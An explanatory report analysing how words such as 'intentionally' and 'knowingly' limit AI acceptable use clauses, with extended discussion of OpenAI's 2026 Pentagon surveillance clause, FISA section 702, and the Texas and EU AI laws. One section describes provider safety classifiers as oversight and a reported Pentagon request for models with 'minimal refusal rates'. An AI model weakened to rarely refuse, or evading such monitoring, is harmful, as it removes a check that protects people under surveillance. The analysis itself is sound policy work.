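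In Hexion v. Huntsman (2008), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that a knowing and intentional breach is a deliberate act that is in itself a breach, "even if breaching was not the conscious object of the act". The court rejected Hexion's argument, which relied on the Model Penal Code, that a breach is intentional only if the party's conscious object was to breach. The judge gave the example of a man who takes someone else's umbrella from a coat check. The man may have a defence if he thought the umbrella was his, but not if he thought stealing was legal or only wanted to stay dry.

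By this reasoning, the security company can't defend itself by saying that it never read the clause, that it thought a weekend outage was too short to count, or that it wanted to stop criminals. But if it hadn't known about the clinic, it would be more like the man who picks up the wrong umbrella by mistake.

The ruling doesn't apply perfectly to use clauses. Hexion had broken its promise in any case, and the words "knowing and intentional" only affected how much it might owe. In a use clause, "intentionally" often decides whether there is a breach. The word also usually describes a harm, such as disrupting medical services, whereas in the merger agreement it described the breach. The security company could still argue that shutting down a server was the only thing it did deliberately.

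New York courts read the related word "willful" more narrowly. In Metropolitan Life v. Noble Lowndes (1994), a supplier had agreed to provide an insurer with customised claims software. CCBJ's *The Public Policy Exception To The Enforceability Of Damage Waiver Clauses* recounts that the work cost more than expected, the insurer refused to pay extra, and the supplier withdrew. The contract limited the supplier's liability except for "intentional misrepresentations, willful acts and gross negligence". The supplier's breach was clearly deliberate, but the state's highest court held that "willful" meant "truly culpable, harmful conduct", not simply choosing not to perform.

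A New York appeal court has since applied that definition to a dispute between Union and Epiq. According to the Commercial DivisionBlog, the court capped damages at $5 million for breach of one clause and $10 million for another, because Union had not shown that the breaches were willful or grossly negligent. The New York Appellate Digest notes that the court read "willful" in light of the words around it. A court could likewise read "intentional" to mean something close to malicious in a use clause that lists "intentional, malicious or fraudulent" uses.

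### The torture memo

US law makes it a crime for officials abroad to commit torture, which it defines as an act "specifically intended" to inflict severe pain or suffering. In *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A*, a Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel memo to the White House, Bybee (2002) concluded that severe pain had to be the interrogator's "precise objective". On this reading, an interrogator who knew that severe pain would result, but did not aim to cause it, lacked the required intent. An honest belief that the conduct would not cause the prohibited harm was a complete defence, even if unreasonable. An official could support this defence by consulting experts or surveying the professional literature.

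The distinction between purpose and knowledge is standard, and Bybee cites Supreme Court cases that draw it. But it fits interrogation badly, because an interrogator who hurts a prisoner to make him talk needs the pain for his plan to work, and so intends it even on the narrow reading. The security company did not need the clinic's outage, so on that reading it did not intend it.

Bybee also conceded that a jury would "in all likelihood" find specific intent if the defendant knew what would happen. The narrow reading was therefore most useful before any trial, when officials were deciding what they could do. Use clauses are likewise usually interpreted first by the customer's own lawyers, while the customer is planning a project the provider may never hear about. A customer who wanted to go ahead could commission an expert report predicting that nobody would be harmed and keep it as evidence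 of good faith.

The department later withdrew the memo, as the Knight First Amendment Institute records. In its 2004 replacement, the department declined to define specific intent precisely and said it would be inappropriate to approve conduct by parsing the term. The department's ethics office also concluded that the withdrawn memo contained "seriously flawed arguments", according to the CUNY New Media Lab.

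The table applies the different readings to the clause against "intentionally disrupting medical services".

| Reading of "intentionally" | The company wants the clinic offline | It knows the clinic will go offline but doesn't want this | It doesn't know about the clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hexion's argument, which the court rejected | breach only if it also aimed to break the contract | no breach | no breach |
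| Purpose, as in the Model Penal Code and the torture memo | breach | no breach | no breach |
| Virtual certainty, as in *Woollin* | breach | breach | no breach |
| Deliberate act, as in the Delaware ruling | breach | breach, if shutting down the server counts as the disruption | probably no breach |

Most disputes, and most of the money at stake, will involve the middle column, because few companies set out to harm a clinic but many accept some damage to outsiders as a side effect of their business. A drafter can settle the point by stating in one sentence whether "intentionally" includes results that the customer knows are practically certain.

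### The case for requiring intent

A customer who wants the word "intentionally" in a clause could argue as follows:

1. To declare a breach is to blame the customer, and people deserve blame only for what they choose.
2. Customers can promise only what they control. They control their own aims, but not everything that a model or its users do.
3. Wider clauses deter useful work, because people avoid anything that might go wrong.
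4. Use clauses should therefore forbid only intended harm.

The claim about blame is plausible, but it doesn't support a threshold as high as purpose. The security company chose to shut down the server knowing what would happen to the clinic. Someone who consciously takes a serious risk has also made a choice. Even criminal law, which can send people to prison, doesn't usually require purpose, and the Model Penal Code accepts recklessness when a statute doesn't specify a mental state. If blame requires choice, only customers who had no idea that anything could go wrong should be excused.

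A provider could also deny that closing an account blames the customer. It ends the service under terms the customer accepted, and contract law binds people to what they agreed to do, whatever they intended. A landlord can similarly end a lease over unpaid rent without calling the tenant a bad person.

Losing access can hurt a customer more than a fine, especially a company whose only product runs on one provider's model. Customers can argue that providers should therefore cut off only those who break the rules on purpose. But a tenant who loses a home after losing a job also suffers badly, and rent is still due from tenants who don't withhold it on purpose. Severe consequences are a reason to give customers warnings, time to fix the problem and a right of appeal.

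One reason to require intent is that a provider that finds a breach of some clauses is accusing the customer of dishonesty. If a provider bans a company for fraud and the company's investors find out, they will conclude that it was dishonest, and that should be true. This supports requiring intent in clauses on fraud and deception, and public AI policies already do roughly this. The argument is much weaker for clauses on outages or privacy, where a breach may show only that something went wrong.

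Contracts can make people responsible for things they don't control. Builders promise to finish by a certain date although they don't control the weather, and insurers promise to pay for fires they can't prevent. Such promises decide who bears the loss, so a customer's lack of control doesn't by itself rule out responsibility. Even if customers should answer only for what they control, that would usually include the side effects they foresee, because they can prevent them by not going ahead.

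Customers' lack of control is a more serious problem when the model causes the harm. A customer who has tested a chatbot thoroughly may still be unable to stop it from insulting one user in a million, and the provider, which trained the model, may be better able to. A small business can't easily insure against such harm. But the natural remedy is to excuse customers who took reasonable care, whereas an intent requirement would also excuse those who tested nothing.

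The strongest objection to a blanket ban on foreseeable harm is that it could deter useful work, which an intent threshold protects. If any outage at a clinic is a breach, the security company may leave the criminals' server running, which harms everyone whose computer they control. The ban would also apply to journalists who expose a fraud knowing that the fraudster's family may suffer for it.

However, an intent requirement protects worthless projects just as well. The company would be equally safe under the clause if it had taken the clinic offline to film a product demonstration, as long as it didn't want the outage. The two cases differ in whether the benefit justified the harm, which the word "intentionally" doesn't address. A recklessness standard does, since it covers only unjustifiable risks, and so does Google's exception for uses whose public benefit substantially outweighs the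 harm. An intent clause may also deter legitimate users. Providers infer intent from prompts and can often act on suspicion, so a novelist researching poisons may avoid the subject even if the clause allows it.

Together, these arguments support requiring some kind of fault for many clauses, and intent for those that amount to an accusation of dishonesty. To justify a general threshold of purpose, a customer would also have to explain why outsiders should bear harms that the customer knew about and could have avoided. That is hard when the outsiders had no part in the contract.

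### Intent in Texas, effect in Europe

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since 1 January 2026, forbids developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected class. Under the Act, a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group, is "not sufficient by itself" to demonstrate that intent.

If an employer's screening model rejects far more older applicants than younger ones, that alone doesn't violate the Texas provision, although it might violate other laws. If the employer's emails also show that it kept the model because it wanted a younger workforce, the figures and the emails together could prove intent. The result is less clear if the employer knows about the gap and keeps the model only because it is cheap. In a constitutional case, Personnel Administrator v. Feeney (1979), the US Supreme Court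 held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. If Texas courts read the act the same way, keeping the model only because it is cheap would not violate it.

Other parts of the act word intent differently. It bars AI systems developed or deployed "with the sole intent" of impairing constitutional rights. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* points out that a company that intends the harm but also has another reason could fall outside this ban. Since almost every commercial system is also meant to make money, the provision may rarely apply. The ban on social scoring by government bodies is wider. An agency must intend to assign a score, but it is enough that the score "results or may result" in unjustified treatment.

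The act was originally much closer to a negligence law. Capriglione's early draft, *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful "differential treatment or impact". It would have required developers, distributors and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of such discrimination. The draft also exempted some chatbots from the high-risk category if they were subject to an acceptable use policy banning discriminatory or harmful content.

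The first bill, introduced in December 2024, died in committee. Fisher Phillips' *The Next State to Regulate AI Will Be...Texas* calls the version that Capriglione introduced in March 2025 "heavily watered-down". The legislature adopted it on 1 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legislature adopted Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Bill (HB 149)*.

Traces of the earlier approach remain. The Texas Legislature kept a presumption that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", although none of the chapter's prohibitions requires reasonable care. The sponsor's statement in its bill analysis mentions AI systems that "may inadvertently compromise data privacy, perpetuate bias" or make mistaken decisions, but the final discrimination rule does not cover inadvertent bias.

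The European Union moved in the opposite direction. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act used purpose wording, banning subliminal techniques used "in order to materially distort a person's behaviour" in a harmful way. In December 2022, the Council, which represents the member states, changed this to "with the objective to or the effect of". The European Parliament adopted the same formula in June 2023 and extended the ban to "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Both changes appear in the provisional agreement reproduced in Algolia's *AI Act*. The final Article 5(1)(a), in *Chapter II* of the act, reads "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" behaviour.

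Under the EU AI Act, the distortion must impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. According to one of the act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, nobody needs to have intended that harm. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* treats "objective or effect" as a separate element of the ban. *Prohibited AI Practices Under the EU AI Act*, a commentary on the guidelines, concludes that "We didn't mean to" is not a defence.

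Intent may still matter under Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, because the ban refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques. Suppose a company tunes a companion chatbot to keep people talking, and the chatbot starts encouraging a user with an eating disorder to starve herself. Nobody at the company intended this. The Texas ban on encouraging self-harm doesn't apply, since it covers only systems deployed in a manner that "intentionally aims" to do so. The European ban could apply because of the effect on the user, but the company might reply that a technique nobody chose can't be purposefully manipulative. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban aren't binding, so the EU's Court of Justice would ultimately decide.

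### When the provider is the one bound

An intent requirement protects whoever makes the promise. The word "intentionally" limits the customer's promise in OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon and the provider's promise in a US procurement rule. The rule comes from an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, setting principles for the large language models that federal agencies buy. Under one principle, developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order requires agencies to write the principles into their contracts. If a vendor doesn't comply and fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

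A vendor's promise not to intentionally make its model politically biased would be very hard to keep without the word "intentionally", because models absorb political leanings from their training data and people disagree about which answers are neutral. With the word included, a vendor whose model leans one way on tax policy can answer that nobody designed it to lean that way.

The different readings of intention matter here too. Suppose a vendor's tests show that a new round of training will almost certainly make the model's answers more partisan, but the vendor goes ahead because the training also improves the model's coding. The vendor has complied if "intentionally" means purposely, but not if it also covers results foreseen as virtually certain. The order's other principle, on truth-seeking, does not mention intent. It says models "shall be truthful" when users ask for facts, so an agency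 that cannot prove what a vendor intended may find it easier to show that the model's answers were false.

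## The surveillance clause in OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

In early 2026, OpenAI agreed to supply AI models for the classified networks of the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The agreement bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the models for domestic surveillance, and lawyers disagree about how much surveillance that word still allows. The dispute is mostly about incidental collection, which means gathering data about people who were not the target. US agencies have obtained large amounts of Americans' data this way, and the government does not consider this intentional surveillance of them.

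### From "any lawful use" to the amendment

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Tillipman (2026) explains in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that this effectively required vendors to give up any restriction stricter than the law.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic feared that using Claude for surveillance could mean "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". A ban on intentional surveillance would not clearly cover this unintended collection.

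On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal. The text in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (OpenAI, 2026) allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes" but not for "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", and it did not mention intent.

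Users and employees protested. Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then asked Emil Michael, the under secretary who had also negotiated with Anthropic, to rework the contract. OpenAI published two additional sentences on 2 March, before the parties had formally signed them.

### "Shall not be intentionally used"

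One of the added sentences contains the prohibition "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". These words follow the opening phrase "Consistent with applicable laws" and the names of three laws: the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA).

An invented example helps to test this wording. An Army unit in Europe is looking for arms smugglers. It buys location data from a broker and asks the model to list every phone that was at a certain port at night. The list has 600 phones, 40 of which belong to American sailors and tourists.

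The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could reinforce the ban or limit it. Tillipman thinks the structure of the agreement suggests a limit, because it defines its restrictions by reference to laws and policies that the Pentagon itself interprets. If so, the unit complies as long as the Pentagon considers the purchase lawful.

The phrase "shall not be used" doesn't specify who the user is. The analyst who typed a request, the officer who ordered it and the Pentagon as an institution might have different aims.

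If "intentionally" means purposely, it excludes the 40 Americans, since the unit was looking for smugglers. It might include them if it also covers results the unit foresaw as virtually certain. The word may also apply to the phone owners' nationality. If it does, an analyst who deliberately follows one phone for a month without knowing that its owner is American has not intentionally surveilled an American.

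*"For"* would let the Pentagon argue, even without "intentionally", that it used the model for finding smugglers, not for surveillance of Americans.

The published text does not define "domestic surveillance". "Domestic" may refer to where people are, in which case the ban would not protect Americans at a European port. But the sentence omits "mass", which OpenAI uses when describing its own red line, so the ban covers surveillance of even a single American. In that respect it is stricter than OpenAI's public promise.

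*"U.S. persons"* is a term from surveillance law. Under FISA it covers citizens, permanent residents and some companies and associations, but not, for example, a foreign student in Boston on a temporary visa.

### "The Department understands"

The other added sentence explains the prohibition. It opens with "For the avoidance of doubt" and records how "the Department understands this limitation", namely as a ban on "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of the same people, including through "the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

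"For the avoidance of doubt" normally clarifies an obligation without adding one. "The Department understands" is weaker than "this limitation prohibits" because it records one party's interpretation, and the Pentagon could later claim that its understanding has changed. But that wording may also help OpenAI. If the Pentagon argued in court that the ban had never applied to purchased data, OpenAI could cite the Pentagon's own written statement that it did.

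"Deliberate" repeats the idea of intent, which makes it harder for OpenAI to dismiss "intentionally" as loose wording. The published text defines neither term.

"Tracking" and "monitoring" cover more than "surveillance" alone. But both can suggest something that continues over time, so the Pentagon might argue that a single question, such as who visited a particular mosque last Friday, is neither. This sentence of the clause omits "domestic", which is some evidence that the ban also protects Americans abroad.

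The most valuable word for OpenAI may be "use". Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, explains that the government has long treated surveillance as collecting data, not what it does with it afterwards. On that view, searching a database for a particular American isn't surveillance if the government already has the data. Suppose the Army analyst notices the 40 American phones and asks the model where they have been since. The request is deliberate, and it looks like tracking through the "use" of purchased information. Laperruque finds the wording encouraging but considers the question unresolved, because the Pentagon could still argue that analysing data it already holds is not tracking, surveillance or monitoring.

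### The criticism of "intentionally"

Tillipman, an associate dean for government procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the word makes compliance depend on how the Pentagon describes a use, not on its effect. The Army unit could record its request as port security or as a search for the movements of everyone at the port, including Americans. The model would produce the same list either way, but the second description looks much more like a breach, and the Pentagon writes the description. Tillipman warns that the qualifier may "swallow the prohibition" unless the contract either defines domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental outputs or requires controls whenever such outputs appear.

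Laperruque, a surveillance specialist at the Center for Democracy & Technology, takes an example from the market in personal data. US Special Operations Command bought bulk location data from a Muslim prayer and Quran app with 98 million users. If only 1% of them were American, the purchase would cover 980,000 Americans:

98,000,000 × 0.01 = 980,000

The 1% figure is an assumption, but it shows how a small share of a large dataset can include a great many people. The military could say that it was interested in foreigners and that the data also happened to include Americans. Laperruque thinks such a purchase would arguably not be "intentional" or "deliberate" tracking, even though it would inevitably include data on Americans.

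The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, similarly points out that officials have for years said programmes aimed at foreigners only incidentally pick up Americans' communications. The EFF also objects to "consistent with applicable laws", because the government has interpreted those laws loosely and resisted court review of its interpretations.

In an informal opinion, the head of one law firm expressed surprise that the ban did not cover negligence, or at least recklessness. A recklessness standard would have required the Army unit to consider whether finding the smugglers justified the risk to Americans' privacy. A negligence standard would also have covered a unit that carelessly overlooked the risk. The Pentagon had a reason to resist both standards, because they would have allowed OpenAI to argue about whether a military operation was justified or carefully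 planned. The Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over what it saw as a vendor's attempt to gain a veto.

The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* describes a Senate hearing in March 2013. Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, whether the National Security Agency (NSA) collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper replied "No, sir", then added "Not wittingly". Within months, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the NSA routinely collected such data. Although Clapper was not interpreting a contract, the exchange shows how a word about state of mind can make a denial sound broader than it is.

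In the same article, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubts that the Pentagon would consider it "surveillance" to compile dossiers on private citizens from federal and commercial databases. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds. Deleting "intentionally" from the clause would not resolve his objection, because it concerns the meaning of "surveillance".

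### What a similar word allows under section 702

Section 702 of FISA is the best evidence of how the word "intentionally" works in practice. It lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual warrant. The government may not "intentionally target" anyone known to be in the United States, or any US person elsewhere. It also may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reaching a particular person in the United States.

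Suppose the NSA targets an engineer in Karachi who works on missile parts. It uses her email address to obtain her messages, including those she exchanges with an American cousin in Houston. The NSA has not intentionally targeted an American, although it could have predicted that it would obtain the cousin's emails. It could not legally have targeted him from the start, but an analyst may later search the database for his name if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence.

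The FBI figures below come from *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The other figures come from the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report Regarding Use of National Security Surveillance Authorities* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

| Section 702 activity | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign targets (estimate) | 268,590 | 291,824 | 349,823 |
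| Terms for US persons that the NSA, CIA and National Counterterrorism Center approved or used to search message contents | 3,755 | 7,845 | 7,724 |
| NSA searches of metadata only, concerning US persons | 8,358 | 6,444 | 8,328 |
| FBI searches concerning US persons | 57,094 | 5,518 | 7,413 |

The number of targets rose by 20% in 2025. The agencies count searches differently, so adding up the rows would not give a meaningful total. None of the rows shows how many Americans' messages the government collected. In 2014, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog, described that number as unknown and potentially large.

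The Washington Post gave a partial answer the same year, after examining about 160,000 intercepted conversations supplied by Snowden. Nine in ten of the account holders were not targets, and nearly half of the files contained details the NSA had marked as belonging to Americans or US residents. The sample came from one leak and is now old, and a high share of non-targets is unsurprising because most people write to many others. The findings are relevant to the word "intentionally" because a programme can obey a ban on targeting Americans and still collect a great deal about them.

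Section 702 supplements its ban on intentional targeting with procedures for handling data. A special court reviews rules on how agencies select targets, keep data and search it. NSA lawyers must approve search terms for US persons before analysts use them on message contents, and the Justice Department checks the approvals afterwards. FBI searches using such terms fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, while the ban on intentional targeting stayed the same. Rules about searching can therefore protect people whom the ban on targeting does not. The published part of OpenAI's contract has no comparable procedure for data obtained incidentally about Americans, although federal law still binds the Pentagon.

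Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress could not agree to renew it, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026). However, the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* explains that the government may continue the surveillance under existing court orders for up to a year after they were issued, which takes the programme to March 2027. OpenAI maintains that its contract refers to surveillance law as it stood at signing, when section 702 was still in force. The contract's standard for lawful use may therefore be a version of FISA that has since partly expired.

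### The case for the amendment

The lawyer Charlie Bullock thought the amendment seemed a significant improvement over the February text on surveillance, and there are good reasons to agree. Axios points out that the original contract mentioned only "private information", which would have left the Pentagon free to analyse location, browsing and financial data from brokers. The amendment explicitly names commercially acquired information, applies to individuals as well as whole populations, and covers the use of data as well as its purchase. The February ban on "unconstrained monitoring", which has no intent requirement, also remains.

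OpenAI added that its services would not go to the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a new agreement. Laperruque calls this a meaningful restriction but asks whether an intelligence agency could get another part of the Pentagon to run a task on its behalf.

An intent requirement also has a practical use for a military customer. Soldiers who capture a militant's phone may find messages from a relative in Detroit. If any processing of an American's data were a breach, the unit could violate the contract by asking the model to translate them. The prohibition needs some limit, and "intentionally" is a simple one. Tillipman's proposed controls would be more precise, because they would let the unit translate the messages but require approval before it searched for the relative by name.

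The Pentagon says the dispute was never about mass surveillance. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports. This reassures people only as far as they agree with the Pentagon on what counts as mass surveillance. The Intercept quotes Senator Wyden as saying that the Pentagon has for years bought and analysed vast amounts of Americans' location and browsing data.

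OpenAI relies on other safeguards besides the wording. It supplies its models only through the cloud, so they run on servers and not on devices in the field. It controls its "safety stack", which includes the models' safety training and classifiers that check how people use the models. Engineers and researchers with security clearances are also "in the loop". OpenAI argues that these measures let it verify for itself that nobody crosses its red lines.

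Tillipman accepts that the safety stack may be the most meaningful protection, at least on paper, because it can stop a use while it is happening. A classifier also doesn't have to establish intent, so OpenAI could set it to flag any output that identifies Americans. But it would need to recognise them as Americans, which is difficult if the Army unit's list contains only device numbers.

It is also unclear which part of the contract prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful use. In his January memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". According to Tillipman, Altman told employees he hoped OpenAI's models would be good enough for the government to work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them". That suggests the arrangement depends partly on the Pentagon's willingness to tolerate the safety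 stack.

### The contract records

In September 2026, The Intercept published articles based on more than 400 pages of records about the Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. It had obtained the records through a lawsuit, and the Pentagon had heavily redacted many of them. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes an OpenAI document dated 27 February, three days before OpenAI announced the surveillance amendment. The document has a section called "System Oversight", but the Pentagon blacked out all of the section's text.

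The document partly supports OpenAI's account of its staff. It provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands. But The Intercept describes their role as helping government employees install and use the system. They could notice misuse while doing this, but that doesn't show that they have the authority to stop it.

A dispute arose over another document, which described "OpenAI Mission Models" as national security models that "have minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. If the final contract included this wording, it would weaken OpenAI's argument that its safety systems make up for gaps in the surveillance clause.

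OpenAI's spokesman responded that the document was an early Pentagon draft and that the company had rejected the phrase. The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version, withdrew the confirmation hours later, and after several days said the document was not final. The Pentagon also denied that the phrase appears in any active contract with OpenAI. In the 27 February version, the text under the same heading is blacked out. The denials may well be true, but outsiders can't check them without the final text.

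### Google's wording and OpenAI's later principles

In April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose". According to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*, the contract states that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control".

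"Intended" in Google's wording describes what the system is for, whereas "intentionally" in OpenAI's clause describes how the customer uses it. Google's wording is broader in that it does not require the Pentagon to have any particular aim, so it could cover mass surveillance that happens as a side effect.

But Google's wording is a weaker promise, because "should not" usually expresses advice rather than the duty that "shall not" creates. It is closer to a model card's list of out-of-scope uses than to a ban. It applies only to "mass" surveillance, and the phrase about human oversight could be read as allowing even that if someone supervises it.

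Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* adds that Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI claims full discretion over its own. Google also cannot see how the Pentagon uses its models on classified networks, so it has less power to act on the harm, even though its terms describe that harm more broadly than OpenAI's. The records in The Intercept's lawsuit contain no oversight section for Google or xAI, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

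OpenAI's later principles for national security partnerships treat surveillance differently from its contract. Under them, the company will not support a government's "unauthorized or unconstrained collection, analysis, or monitoring" of people within its jurisdiction. This definition includes analysis, which counters the argument that surveillance ends once the government has the data. It also protects the foreign student in Boston, and it does not use "intentionally" or "deliberate".

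The test depends instead on authorisation and constraint. For a purchase like that of the prayer app data, the result would depend on who approved it and what limits applied to the data, not on whether the military was aiming at Americans. This is easier to check, but a government can meet the test by authorising itself. Other parts of the definition still involve aims, such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights.

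The principles also call for government overseers with enough authority, expertise and access to examine high-risk uses, with audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk warrants them. The principles are company policy, so they bind the Pentagon only if OpenAI writes them into a contract.

### What OpenAI could do about a breach

OpenAI has said publicly that it could terminate the contract, "as with any contract". Tillipman explains that this may not be so simple, because the government has powers that an ordinary customer lacks and a vendor's remedies depend on the type of agreement.

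Under most federal contracts, which follow the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a vendor in a dispute typically has to keep working and claim compensation later, which can take months or years. Money would be a poor remedy for unlawful surveillance, because OpenAI would struggle to put a price on its own loss and most of the harm falls on the people under surveillance. Those people are not parties to the contract, so they would probably have to rely on privacy or constitutional law.

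The alternative is an Other Transaction agreement, which falls outside that regulation and is often used by the Pentagon for prototypes. The parties negotiate their own rules on disputes and termination, so OpenAI may have stronger or weaker rights than usual. OpenAI's agreement is probably one of these. The Intercept's records show that it developed from a July 2025 prototype deal, and Tillipman identifies Anthropic's parallel deal as an Other Transaction agreement.

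Even a clear right to terminate has limits, because the surveillance has already taken place by the time OpenAI uses it. Tillipman also cites a Washington Post report that, if Anthropic told the military to stop using its model Claude, the administration would use government powers to keep Claude until a replacement was ready.

The word "intentionally" also makes the clause risky for OpenAI to enforce. To show a breach, OpenAI would need evidence of what the Pentagon was trying to do, and much of that evidence would be in classified orders and emails. If OpenAI cut off service and a court then found that the surveillance was incidental, OpenAI could be in breach and owe damages. A clause based on the system's outputs would be easier to enforce, because OpenAI could check compliance in the system's logs, if it has access to them.

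### Where the Anthropic cases stand

The litigation over Anthropic's exclusion has produced two conflicting outcomes under different statutes. On 27 August 2026, the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, and that Hegseth's supply chain designation violated the procurement statute he had relied on. The judge accepted that the Pentagon is free to choose another vendor.

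Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld that designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Neither ruling decides what OpenAI's clause means. But if the appeals ruling stands, a provider that wants a stricter surveillance clause than the Pentagon will accept has to consider that it could be designated a supply chain risk as well as lose the sale.

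On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

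## Knowledge, and whose knowledge counts

Replacing "intentionally" with "knowingly" in OpenAI's clause would have removed most of the argument about what the Pentagon intended. An Army unit that keeps tracking 40 phones after recognising them as American is doing so knowingly, even if it only wants to find smugglers. But "knowingly" is hard to apply to large customers. They often know that harm will happen without knowing to whom, and the employee who knows about a problem is often not the one who signed the contract.

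For knowledge, the *Model Penal Code* requires awareness of a fact but practical certainty about a result. Suppose a payments company uses an AI tool to screen account applicants and automatically refuses anyone the tool flags as a fraudster. Its use clause says it "shall not knowingly refuse a service to anyone on false grounds". Under the Code's test, the company would have to be aware that the flag against a particular applicant was false, because that is a fact. If the clause also mentioned financial loss, which is a result, the company would have to be practically certain that refusing her would cost her money.

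### Actual and constructive knowledge

Actual knowledge is what someone is aware of. Constructive knowledge is what they would have known if they had taken reasonable care, and contracts usually express it as "should have known". If an analyst at the payments company has read a letter proving that an applicant is honest, the analyst actually knows that the flag is false. If the letter is still unread in a tray that a careful analyst would have emptied, the analyst has only constructive knowledge.

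A clause that covers what the customer "knew or should have known" has a negligence threshold, because someone with only constructive knowledge does not actually know. *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (Diamantis, 2019) quotes the legal scholar Warren Seavey on why the law distinguishes constructive from actual knowledge. Seavey argues that if people counted as knowing everything they could have learned with reasonable effort, a student too lazy to finish medical school would be answerable for the rest of his life for what the average physician knows.

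Agreements to buy companies often define "knowledge". A seller may promise that "to the seller's knowledge" nobody is about to sue the business. The definition then specifies whether this covers only what certain named executives actually know, or also what they would have learned by making reasonable enquiries. An AI acceptable use clause could define knowledge in the same way.

A definition can also fall between the two. The False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government, defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth. According to the D.C. Circuit (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, this covers some constructive knowledge but not honest mistakes or mere negligence.

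### Knowing that someone will be harmed, but not who

Suppose the payments company runs 200,000 checks a month and the tool wrongly flags 0.5% of the people it checks. All the figures in this example are invented. The company can expect to refuse about 1,000 honest people every month:

200,000 × 0.005 = 1,000

It doesn't know who they will be. If the errors are independent, the number will almost always be between 900 and 1,100, and the chance of a month with no errors is practically zero.

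In *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012), Kenneth Simons, an American scholar of tort and criminal law, distinguishes statistical knowledge, which is awareness that an activity will harm some people, from individualised knowledge, which is awareness that an act will harm a particular victim. He finds the distinction hard to justify but gives it a qualified defence. On his account, a company owner who goes ahead with a large construction project, confident that several workers will be badly hurt or killed, is ordinarily not culpable at all, whereas someone who knowingly causes the death of one particular worker ordinarily is.

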